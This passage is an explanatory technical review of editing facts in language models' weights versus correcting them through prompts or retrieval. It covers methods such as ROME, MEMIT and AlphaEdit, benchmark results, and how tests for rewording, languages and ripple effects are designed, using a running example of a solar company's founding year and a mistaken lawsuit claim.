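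All of these methods need access to the weights, so a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could use them on its own models, and a company that runs a downloaded open model could use them on its copy. A company that rents a model through an API can't, and neither can the solar installer. The largest model in the experiments described here had 20 billion parameters. A ROME edit is easy to undo, since the operator can store the column and the row and subtract their product later. But the edit fits only the weights it was computed for, so each new version of the model needs a new edit.

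### Tests on errors that models really make

Huang and colleagues presented their benchmark, HalluEditBench, at the ICLR conference in 2025. To build it, they took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, covering 26 topics in areas such as business, health and geography, and removed those that would give a question more than one right answer. They then asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about the rest. Each model got more than 12,000 wrong, and they sampled about 2,000 errors per model.

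GPT-4o then wrote further questions about each fact, and the researchers checked them by hand. The benchmark scores efficacy, generalization, portability and locality, and adds robustness. Efficacy is zero before editing because every model got the original question wrong. Generalization also covers yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Portability covers chains of up to six steps. For example, after a correction to who OpenAI's chief scientist is, a question might ask where that person was born. Locality questions ask about another attribute of the same subject, such as who OpenAI's chief executive is. To measure robustness, the tester tells the model up to ten times that its answer is wrong and counts how often the model keeps to the corrected fact.

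Huang and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT with three kinds of fine-tuning, with GRACE (which stores replacement values inside the model) and with putting the new fact in the prompt. On efficacy, GRACE generally came first and the prompt second, and neither changes the original weights. LoRA fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT came next, followed by two methods that fine-tune a single layer.

GRACE lost its lead when the question changed, as it had in the other tests described earlier, and it answered fewer of the varied questions correctly than the unedited model did. ROME and MEMIT either raised these scores slightly or lowered them, and only the prompt clearly helped. On questions that needed several steps, most methods did worse than the unedited model, and the prompt helped marginally at best.

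The locality results matter most for a company that wants one fact corrected. On two of the three models, ROME and MEMIT changed more than 60% of the other answers about the same subject. Correcting the founding year may therefore also change the head office or chief executive that the model gives. Some of the changed answers may have been wrong before, and a few may have improved. These changes fit ROME's method, which replaces a single value that several facts share.

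Robustness was ROME's and MEMIT's strongest result. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, their corrections held almost as well after ten rounds of contradiction as at the start. Corrections made in the prompt or with GRACE were much less robust. Every method's score fell sharply on Llama 2 7B, so robustness depended as much on the model as on the method.

Results also depended on the subject. One kind of single-layer fine-tuning left about 60% of the other answers about businesses unchanged on Llama 2 7B and almost none on Mistral 7B. An operator therefore has to test the edit on its own model and kind of fact rather than rely on a published average.

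### The geometric argument against editing weights

Ren and colleagues argue that edits to weights do damage for a reason that better aim can't remove. Their paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, begins with the outputs of one layer for a large sample of texts. These outputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction *k*, a number called the singular value, σₖ, measures the variation over *n* texts, and the typical size of the output in that direction is σₖ/√*n*. If an edit shifts the output by *c*ₖ in that direction, the shift relative to the typical size is

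$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

The same shift is therefore proportionally much larger in a weak direction than in a strong one. Over 100,000 texts, the largest singular value in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B was about 4,922 and the smallest was 0.0000385. A shift of 0.001 is less than 0.01% of the typical size in the strongest direction, but more than 8,000 times the typical size in the weakest. Later layers then process this distorted output, which could affect answers unrelated to the edited fact.

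The argument assumes that the layer's outputs have very weak directions, a condition that Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. It also assumes that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect, and that the directions stay roughly the same during editing. If these assumptions hold and the shifts from *T* edits all point the same way, *R*ₖ in the weakest direction grows *T*-fold.

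The measurements support the first assumption well. All four models tested had very weak directions in at least some layers. The second assumption mostly holds for single edits in chatbot-style models, but it holds less well in T5-3B, which has a different design. The third fails as edits accumulate. After 20 ROME edits to Llama 3.1 8B, even the ten strongest directions had largely changed. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the real damage may be worse than their formula predicts.

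The link from *R*ₖ to wrong answers is much weaker. A weak direction may carry nothing that the model uses, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large *R*ₖ doesn't by itself imply a failure. Their results for AlphaEdit show this. After one AlphaEdit edit to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, *R*ₖ exceeded 1 in all but one of the 4,096 directions in most of the layers measured. Yet after 100 such edits, the model averaged 53.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 53.5% before editing.

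For ROME and MEMIT, larger values of *R*ₖ were associated with worse editing scores, with rank correlations for efficacy of −0.86 and −0.96 respectively. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Even the strong correlations don't show that distortion causes the damage, because both grow with the number of edits.

Some of the measured shifts may come from the measurement itself rather than from the edits. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average shift after one edit was 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit alike. In the same layer of Llama 2 13B, it was 9.36 or 9.37 for these three and for WISE, which stores new facts in additional parameters. Methods that work so differently should rarely agree this closely, so something in the measurement that all the runs shared may have produced much of the shift. The argument is a good reason to test unrelated answers after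 an edit, but an operator can't use it to predict how much harm one edit will do.

### One edit compared with retrieval

Ren and colleagues also compared weight edits with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), the retrieval method described earlier, which puts a stored correction in the prompt. The table gives their results for one correction at a time on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each figure is the percentage of answers that another model judged right, averaged over 100 facts. In a check of 250 judgments, 96% of that model's judgments matched those made by people. The last column also counts right answers, whereas the earlier locality formula counts unchanged ones.

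| Correction | Original question (efficacy) | Reworded question (generalization) | Implied answers (portability) | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 18 | 3 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 9 | 13.5 |
| MEND | 36 | 42 | 15 | 10.5 |
| GRACE | 31 | 3 | 4 | 15.5 |
| SCR | 85 | 84 | 42 | 15.5 |

SCR gave about twice as many right answers to the original question as the best weight edit and did not lower the score on unrelated questions. A single ROME edit cut the model's score on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3%. AlphaEdit lowered this score far less, as its design would suggest, but was worse at rewordings and implied answers.

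Weight edits did much better on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that answers directly. After one edit, efficacy was 80% for ROME, 83% for AlphaEdit and 79% for MEMIT. SCR scored 84% on the same model with the whole set of corrections stored, so retrieval had hardly any advantage on the original question. It did much better on what followed from the correction, where SCR scored 46% and the three weight-editing methods scored between 9% and 13%. An operator who tested only the question "What is Alder Valley Solar's founding year?" would miss this difference.

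On Qwen3-14B, a larger model, ROME got 68% of the original questions right after a single edit, while SCR got 49%. SCR was still ahead on reworded questions, by 58% to 45%, and on implied answers, by 35% to 5%. With the full set of corrections stored, SCR's score on the original questions rose to 85%, which is odd, since more records should make it harder to pick the right one. The abstract's claim that retrieval is consistently stronger than every weight-editing method under all conditions tested holds only for the average of the four scores.

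The results for MEND may be too low. Its efficacy on Llama 3.1 8B was only 18%, far below the scores in earlier papers. Ren and colleagues ran all methods with the EasyEdit software library. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses the same library to test edits to models' moral judgments, left MEND out after unexpected performance problems and cited a likely programming error as the cause. AlphaEdit's results also depend on the setup, and Ren and colleagues could not get it to work on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B.

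Entrenched errors were no harder to edit than weak ones. Ren and colleagues divided the facts by how confident Llama 3.1 8B was in its old answer. After one edit, ROME's efficacy was 83% for the confident errors and 78% for the others, while MEMIT's was 85% and 66%. This fits the earlier point about stable associations. If a model outputs "2009" however the question is worded, a weight edit may work better than a correction in the prompt.

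A claim about an event usually contains several facts, and weight edits handled such claims poorly. For a dataset of events, GPT-4o split each event into simple facts for the weight-editing methods, while SCR received the original text. With one event at a time, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17% of the questions about the event correctly after ROME edits and 44% with SCR. Its score on unrelated questions fell from 57% to 23% with ROME and to 53% with SCR.

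### Reasoning models that return to the old fact

ROME's efficacy was 80% on Llama 3.1 8B but 36% on the DeepSeek model in the table, although the two models are built alike. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may store knowledge in a more distributed way and depend more on long stretches of text. Judging by their examples, efficacy may also be lower because the model begins with the new answer and then reasons its way back to the old one.

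In one test, an edit taught the model that the star Tau Herculis is in "Hornax", an invented constellation. The edited model first answered Hornax, then said this was the Latin name for Hercules and gave Hercules as its final answer. Another edit taught the model that the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, was "Dagobert". The model began with Dagobert, interrupted itself with "Wait, no", and ended with Clovis I. In both cases the edit changed the model's first answer, but its reasoning drew on knowledge the edit had not changed. The model also made up an explanation to connect its first answer to that knowledge.

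The old founding year could return in the same way. A reasoning model might begin with 2014, recall an article about the company's tenth anniversary in 2019, and conclude that 2009 must be right. But the edits in these tests introduced false facts, and a model should contradict a true correction to an obscure fact less often. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have lowered the scores by cutting off some models before they gave a final answer. An operator should allow the model its normal length, judge the final answer, and check the reasoning for signs of the old year.

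Ren and colleagues call their theory "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory." They think weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions or with better safeguards against side effects.

### One edit and thousands

Weight editing's bad reputation comes largely from long series of edits, which an operator correcting one false claim doesn't need. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROME's efficacy fell from 80% after one edit to 73% after ten, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT scored 71% after 500 edits but zero after 1,000. AlphaEdit lasted longest, with 83% after 50 edits and 69% after the full dataset. On the DeepSeek model, ten ROME edits lowered the mathematics score by less than three percentage points, but 100 reduced it to zero.

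*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found a similar decline in GPT-J, where successive edits increasingly affected other facts. The model lost about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME. The study also found that a single bad edit can destabilize a model, and that this risk is higher with ROME than with MEMIT.

An operator that makes one edit for each complaint will eventually accumulate a long series of edits. It can avoid this by keeping the original weights and a list of all corrections, then applying the whole list to those weights as one MEMIT batch whenever a new complaint arrives. In Meng's test of 10,000 true facts on GPT-J, a single MEMIT batch reached an efficacy of 96.7%, against 21.0% for ROME edits made one after another. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6% after the batch, compared with 27.0% before it. The scoring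 was more lenient than Ren's but was the same for both methods. After each new batch, the operator has to repeat its tests for every correction on the list, because the batch produces a different set of weights.

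## Whether the correction holds when the question is worded differently

Users will ask when Alder Valley Solar started, using wordings that the operator never tested. Published success rates for weight edits often poorly predict the answers these users will get, partly because of how the tests collect answers.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

Many editing studies use teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The test asks the model for one token at a time, and before each new token it replaces whatever the model chose earlier with the right tokens. If the right answer to question *q* consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the score is the share of tokens that the model gets right with this help:

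$$\text{match ratio}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'}P_\theta(y'\mid q,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})=y_k\}$$

In real use, the model continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, where an edited model is asked who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer". Under teacher forcing, the model also begins with "Beyoncé", but the test replaces that with "BC", and the model then gets three of the five words right.

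The match ratio can be misleadingly high even when the model makes few mistakes. If the model gets each token of a five-token answer right 90% of the time, given that the earlier tokens are right, its match ratio is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and tested each model on the ones it had answered wrong. They put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another model judge the answer. After single edits to Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and GRACE 1.2%. Changing only the evaluation method lowered the average over three models from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older dataset, so harder questions were not the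 main reason for the low scores.

Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so the test doesn't score anything the model would have added. Fixing the length raised scores more than supplying the tokens did. On Llama 3 8B, 78.3% of ROME's answers passed when the test cut them to the right length, but only 55.6% passed when they ran until the model stopped generating. Removing the supplied tokens lowered ROME's match ratio from 93.0% to 85.1%. Some edited models kept repeating the right answer, while others added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues count both as errors, though users would mind the repetition less.

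If "2014" is a single token, teacher forcing doesn't give the model any part of the founding year. But the answer "2014, although it has installed panels since 2009" would still pass a test that checks the output only up to the year.

With realistic scoring, rewording the question lowered ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 57.0%, and MEMIT's from 64.9% to 56.6%. Ren and colleagues also scored written answers, so their figures for weight edits don't need to be lowered in the same way. Yang and colleagues did not test corrections in the prompt.

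### Negated questions and true-or-false checks

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models' answers depend on the words around a name. They applied nine editing methods to two open models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 for each of four datasets. One edit changes the model's answer for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give the same answer after "is not".

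The table gives the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, in percent. The first three columns show how often the model gave the edited answer, and the last shows how often it called the new fact true.

| Dataset | Plain question | Negated question | Plain question after a negated edit | True-or-false check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
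| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |

The negated questions from Wiki-CounterFact are a clear exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset. On the other three datasets, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from editing, because the paper reports no scores for unedited models on negated questions. If the unedited model also completes "is not" with its favoured answer, "French", the weakness was there before the edit. A model with a single edit may also do better than one with 2,000.

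The result is plausible, since these edits take effect at the end of the name, before the model has read "is" or "is not".

The column for negated edits matters most for a retraction. After Liu and colleagues edited the model with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", it usually answered "English" to the plain question. A weight edit based on "The attorney general did not sue Alder Valley Solar" could likewise strengthen the link between the company and the lawsuit. Denials inside the sentence worked much better in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. This is probably because fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the word "not", whereas these edits treat it as part of the prompt and only make the next word more probable.

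The gap was larger in true-or-false checks on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of plain questions but called the new fact true in only 37.3% of checks. The scoring makes this gap look somewhat larger than it is, because Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model called true both before and after the edit. A fact that the model called true before the edit was therefore counted only if the model failed to call it true afterward.

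### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the edited model choose between the old and new answers. Some versions of the test also offered "uncertain". They use the term "surface compliance" for when a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't pick it from the list. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three methods: AlphaEdit; RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to work out its changes; and UltraEdit, which needs no training.

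They also repeated the multiple-choice test with a short passage in the prompt. The unedited model wrote the passage for the old answer from memory, and a larger model wrote the one for the new answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Picks it, no passage | Picks it after a passage for the old answer | Picks it after a passage for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
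| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

Surface compliance was common with RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit typically made the new answer thousands of times more probable than the old one in open questions, but the model picked the new answer less than half the time. The table shows small gains over no editing for both methods, although Gu and colleagues write that they did worse. AlphaEdit's two scores were almost equal, so the problem depends on the editing method.

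A passage in the prompt affected the answer more than the edits did, whichever answer the passage supported. The unedited model picked the new answer more often when given a passage supporting it than the AlphaEdit model did without a passage. When the passage supported the old answer, the AlphaEdit model went back to that answer even more often than the unedited model. Editing the weights to correct the founding year may therefore help little if the search returns a page that gives the year as 2009.

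Gu and colleagues then replaced the new facts with false alternatives, and in a third round edited the new facts back in. With AlphaEdit, the model picked the new answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, but only 56.8% after the third. They conclude that conflicting edits leave lasting traces. But the model had received 3,000 edits by then, and there was no comparison with 3,000 unrelated edits, so the number of edits alone could explain the drop. An operator that has kept the original weights can avoid both problems by starting again from those weights.

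*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a way to undo chosen edits and keep the rest. The method succeeds if the resulting model matches the original model on the reversed facts and the edited model on the others. An operator can make the same two comparisons after withdrawing any correction.

Gu and colleagues treat the multiple-choice test as evidence of whether an edit has changed the model's memory, but its results also depend on the format. Adding the "uncertain" option raised the rate at which the unedited model chose the new answer from about 40% to about 50%, although an extra option should not make either of the others more likely to be chosen.

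In another experiment, multiple choice was the easiest format. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, used ROME to reverse what Llama 3.1 8B said about politicians' positions. The edited model picked the new position 94.5% of the time when it could answer only with a letter, but passed 33.0% of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. The second test was stricter because the analysis also had to support the choice.

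Multiple choice is therefore better treated as another question format than as a direct measure of what the model believes. It still belongs in the tests, because users ask questions like "Was it 2009 or 2014?"

### Rewording, tone and spelling

Even unedited models can change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but provoke wrong answers. They used only questions that the model being tested had first answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a dataset of short factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of these questions when given a single paraphrase, and on 26.0% it failed on at least one of five paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 34.8% and 71.1%.

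These paraphrases were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users' questions should cause fewer failures. A wrong answer may still come from the wording rather than the correction. To check, an operator can use the same wordings to ask the model about companies whose founding years never needed correcting.

Training on varied wordings makes answers more consistent. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases, then asked each test question in up to eight ways. The share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%, so the gain came from consistency rather than new knowledge. This supports using many wordings in the fine-tuning set for the founding year.

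A correction in the prompt may hold up better under rewording, since it was the only method that clearly helped with varied questions in tests by Huang and colleagues. A retrieval patch can also fail if the search doesn't find the record. *Out of Style* (2025) reports that changes in formality, readability, politeness and grammar, including typos, made both the search and the answers worse. Performance fell more in systems that use retrieval than in models answering on their own. Using larger models, reranking the results, or searching with a model-written draft answer did not consistently solve the problem.

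A user who types "wen did aldr vally solar start" may therefore still get 2009 from the weights, even though the correction record is accurate. The operator can reduce this risk by matching company names even when they are misspelled.

### Other languages

A weight edit made in English often fails in other languages. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested English edits to Llama 3.1 8B in five languages. With the AlphaEdit method on the CounterFact dataset, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so the Hindi, Chinese and Urdu results are weak.

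The formula for a ROME edit helps explain this. If *k*′ is the key that the model computes for the same subject in another language, the edit changes the output for that key by

$$\hat W k'-Wk'=\alpha\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad \alpha=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor α is the share of the English change that reaches the other language. It peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. Verma and colleagues also found that a large part of the change another language needs is perpendicular to the English change, so making the English edit stronger would not supply that part.

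Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, found that Chinese and English edits act almost independently. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and measured the percentage of answer tokens that were right. Edits made in Chinese scored 63.2% in Chinese but only 19.6% in English. Even the English score may not show any transfer, since PMET, a related method, scored about the same in English whichever language the edits used. Making each edit in both languages raised the MEMIT score in English to 72.7% and left the Chinese score at 63.2%. When Hu and colleagues gave the same fact a different new value in each language, the model answered differently in each, so a model could say 2014 in English and 2009 in Chinese.

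Other methods transfer edits between languages better. The method in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) improved on the best earlier method by 6.76% on average when the edits were in English. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits can spread to languages in which no edits were made. The company's name may also help, because it usually stays in Latin letters in a Spanish or German question, and Verma and colleagues cite evidence that edits transfer better between languages that share a script.

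A notice in the system prompt doesn't depend on matching keys, since the correction is in the model's context whatever the language of the question. It should transfer more easily across languages, though none of these studies tested this. A retrieval patch may fail before the correction reaches the model if a Hindi question and an English record have dissimilar embeddings. Storing a translation of each record is an easy precaution.

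### Long answers and later turns

A long answer can start with the corrected fact and then contradict it. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), the standard for such tests is that the edited fact stays consistent throughout a long text, such as a full biography. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a ROME edit made Mistral 7B state that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership. The model then called this claim "a bit misleading" and described her support for gun control. After the same edit, Llama 3.1 8B stopped after one sentence and gave no evidence.

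Cao and colleagues reduced the problem by editing twice. They had the edited model write evidence for the new position, then repeated the edit with the position and the evidence together as the target. ROME's score on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.99 to 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means the answer gives the new position with consistent evidence. The evidence was invented because the positions were false. For the founding year, an operator could use the company's real registration record instead. This might stop the model from returning to 2009 later in a profile, but Cao and colleagues did not test true positions.

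The operator can score a long answer by splitting it into single facts and checking each one. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long factual answers in conversations, does this with its reference answers, a task that took annotators about 300 hours. Checking a profile of one small company for two claims takes far less work.

Later turns in a conversation can also weaken a correction. In a three-turn test by Cao and colleagues, the improved ROME edit scored 1.71 on the first question, 0.65 on the second and zero on the third. But the second and third questions disputed the model's answer, so the test doesn't show whether an ordinary long conversation would weaken the correction. The operator should also ask about the company after several messages on another subject, without challenging the model's answers.

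### A grid of wordings for Alder Valley Solar

The grid below covers these variations for both claims. Questions about what follows from each fact need tests of their own.

| Variation | Founding year | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What year did Alder Valley Solar start? | Did the attorney general sue Alder Valley Solar in 2023? |
| Reworded | How far back does Alder Valley Solar go? | Has the state ever taken Alder Valley Solar to court? |
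| Casual, with typos | wen did aldr vally solar start | did the state sue aldr vally solar |
| Negated | Which is not Alder Valley Solar's founding year, 2009 or 2014? | Is it correct that the attorney general never sued Alder Valley Solar? |
| True or false, corrected version | Alder Valley Solar started in 2014. True or false? | There is no record of a state lawsuit against Alder Valley Solar. True or false? |
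| True or false, old version | Alder Valley Solar started in 2009. True or false? | The attorney general sued Alder Valley Solar in 2023. True or false? |
| Side by side | Did Alder Valley Solar start in 2009 or 2014? | Did the state sue Alder Valley Solar or another company? |
| Evidence first | Go through the evidence on when Alder Valley Solar started, then give the year. | Go through the evidence for a state lawsuit against Alder Valley Solar, then give a conclusion. |
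| Long answer | Write a 500-word history of Alder Valley Solar. | Write a 500-word profile of Alder Valley Solar for homeowners. |
| Spanish | ¿En qué año empezó Alder Valley Solar? | ¿Demandó el fiscal general a Alder Valley Solar en 2023? |
| Later turn | After ten messages about roof repairs: When did Alder Valley Solar start? | After ten messages about choosing panels: Any legal trouble at Alder Valley Solar? |

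Both true-or-false versions are necessary, because a model that answers "true" to everything would pass the first and fail the second. The Spanish row stands for every language in which the product has many users. Someone has to read the long answers in full, since the old year may appear only in the last paragraph.

The operator should run the grid before and after the correction, using the product's real system prompt, and keep the grid's exact wordings out of any training data. It should also report each row separately. If the model passes nine of the eleven rows every time and always fails the two true-or-false rows, its average is 82%, but everyone who asks whether the claim is true still gets the wrong answer.

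## Whether the correction reaches what follows from the claim

A chatbot may give the right founding year for Alder Valley Solar however the question is worded, and still tell a customer in December 2026 that the company has 17 years' experience when it is only 12 years old. A correction's ripple set is the set of answers that it affects or might wrongly affect. Some of these answers must change, some must stay the same, and for others the correction doesn't determine the right answer.

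| Question | Group | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| How old is Alder Valley Solar? | Must change | 12 years in December 2026, not 17 |
| Had it started by 2012? | Must change | No |
| When did Alder Valley Roofing start? | Must stay | The roofing firm's own year |
| How many homes has it fitted with panels? | Left open | Any supported figure that counts no work before 2014 |
| Which firms did the attorney general sue in 2023? | Must change | A list without Alder Valley Solar |
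| Did the attorney general sue a firm that really was on that list? | Must stay | Yes |
| Which solar installer did the attorney general sue in 2023? | Must change | Another firm if court records show one, otherwise none |
| Is it safe to sign a contract with Alder Valley Solar? | Left open | Any reasoned answer that doesn't rely on the lawsuit |

An answer in the open group still fails if it repeats the target claim. For example, the correction doesn't establish that the contract is safe, so the model may still warn about it, but the answer fails if the warning cites the lawsuit.

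### The tests behind the published scores

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" and a benchmark called RippleEdits. One of the paper's examples adds a sibling for the musician Prince. The table shows the paper's six types of test, with versions for the Alder Valley chatbot.

| Test type | Prince | Alder Valley Solar |
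|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Is Prince now a sibling of the new sibling? | Had the company started by 2012? |
| Compositionality I (a fact about the new answer) | What is the sibling's profession? | Who won the men's football World Cup in the year the company started? |
| Compositionality II (the subject reached through another fact) | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | When did the installer that fitted the library's panels start? |
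| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | When did AV Solar start? |
| Preservation | Does the model still list his other siblings? | Does the model still list the attorney general's real lawsuits? |
| Relation specificity | Who is his mother? | Where is the company's head office? |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, weight edits scored between 38% and 66% on average, depending on the model and method. Putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", did better. Its average score across the benchmark's three parts was 29 percentage points higher than ROME's on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on the larger GPT-NeoX.

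Edits carried over to their logical consequences less often when the subject was popular. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the logical generalization score was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit has more to change when the subject is popular, because more facts depend on it. A small solar installer should be closer to the randomly chosen subjects.

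The two methods also failed in different ways. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failed answers from LLaMA for each method. With the prompt, the model declined to answer in 71% of them and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 18%. With ROME, those shares were 45% and 34.5%. In the remaining failures, the model gave the old answer. Declining to answer does little harm when the question is about the lawsuit, but it is a regression when a customer asks about the head office.

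*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also name Sunak's wife when asked who the prime minister is married to. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled about 90% of the new facts but answered fewer than 8% of the multi-step questions correctly. Before the edits, it had answered more than 40% of them correctly, judged by the old facts.

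### Scores in 2026

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits from RippleEdits in batches of ten. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. JNO is their own method.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
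| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit almost always changed the requested fact, but the model still got about four in ten of the logical consequences wrong. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, who tested single edits and left out the unsuccessful ones. Huang and colleagues also gave every method a set of machine-generated related facts with each edit, some to update and some to preserve. These facts may not match the test questions, but the scores still show that supplying some consequences doesn't guarantee that the model will get the others right.

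To measure both kinds of failure, Huang and colleagues define a positive and a negative ripple rate. The positive rate works like the portability score: of the answers that must change, it is the share that the edited model gets right. The negative rate (NRR) covers the set *S* of questions whose answers must stay. With *f*⁰ and *f*¹ again for the model before and after the edit, and *y*ⱼ for the right answer, it is

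$$\text{NRR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\mathbb{1}\{f^0(x_j)=y_j\ \text{and}\ f^1(x_j)\neq y_j\}$$

The negative rate counts only right answers that became wrong, unlike the locality score. Averaged over five weight-editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate was 62.5% and the negative rate was 64.7%. The edits therefore damaged answers that should have stayed the same about as often as they fixed answers that should have changed.

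The two problems are connected, because one change to the weights produces both effects. JNO therefore plans the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together before it changes any weights. With *k*ᵢ for the key of each fact to be changed, *v*ᵢ for its planned value and *o*ᵢ\* for its new answer, the method minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

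The first sum favours values that produce the right answers. The second penalizes large changes, especially when *d*ᵢ is high, which means the key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to preserve. The third penalizes very different values for facts with similar keys, because a single matrix would need a large change to produce them. Removing the second sum lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points, and removing the third lowered logical generalization by 10.9. JNO also cancels an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requests.

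Retrieval does far better than weight editing on chained questions. Guo and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B answered 4.0% of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions correctly with ROME, 3.6% with fine-tuning, and 53.1% with their own retrieval method. They attribute the low weight-editing scores to the large number of edits, so a single edit should do better.

The method splits a question into smaller ones. At each step, the model generates and answers up to three sub-questions, and the system checks each answer against the stored corrections. It follows the two most promising lines of reasoning, then chooses the answer with the highest average score along its path. To compare three installers' experience, the system could treat each founding year as a separate sub-question and apply the correction to just one of them. On harder versions of the questions, with longer contexts, accuracy fell to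 27.9%. GPT-4o reached 60.8% on the standard questions with the same method, and since it is an old model, a current one would probably do better.

Some errors in these scores come from the benchmark. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in 998 of 3,000 commonly used MQuAKE cases, an edit from another case changes the right answer. A system that stores all the edits together can therefore be marked wrong despite reasoning correctly. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that multi-step editing needs reliable evaluations to advance.

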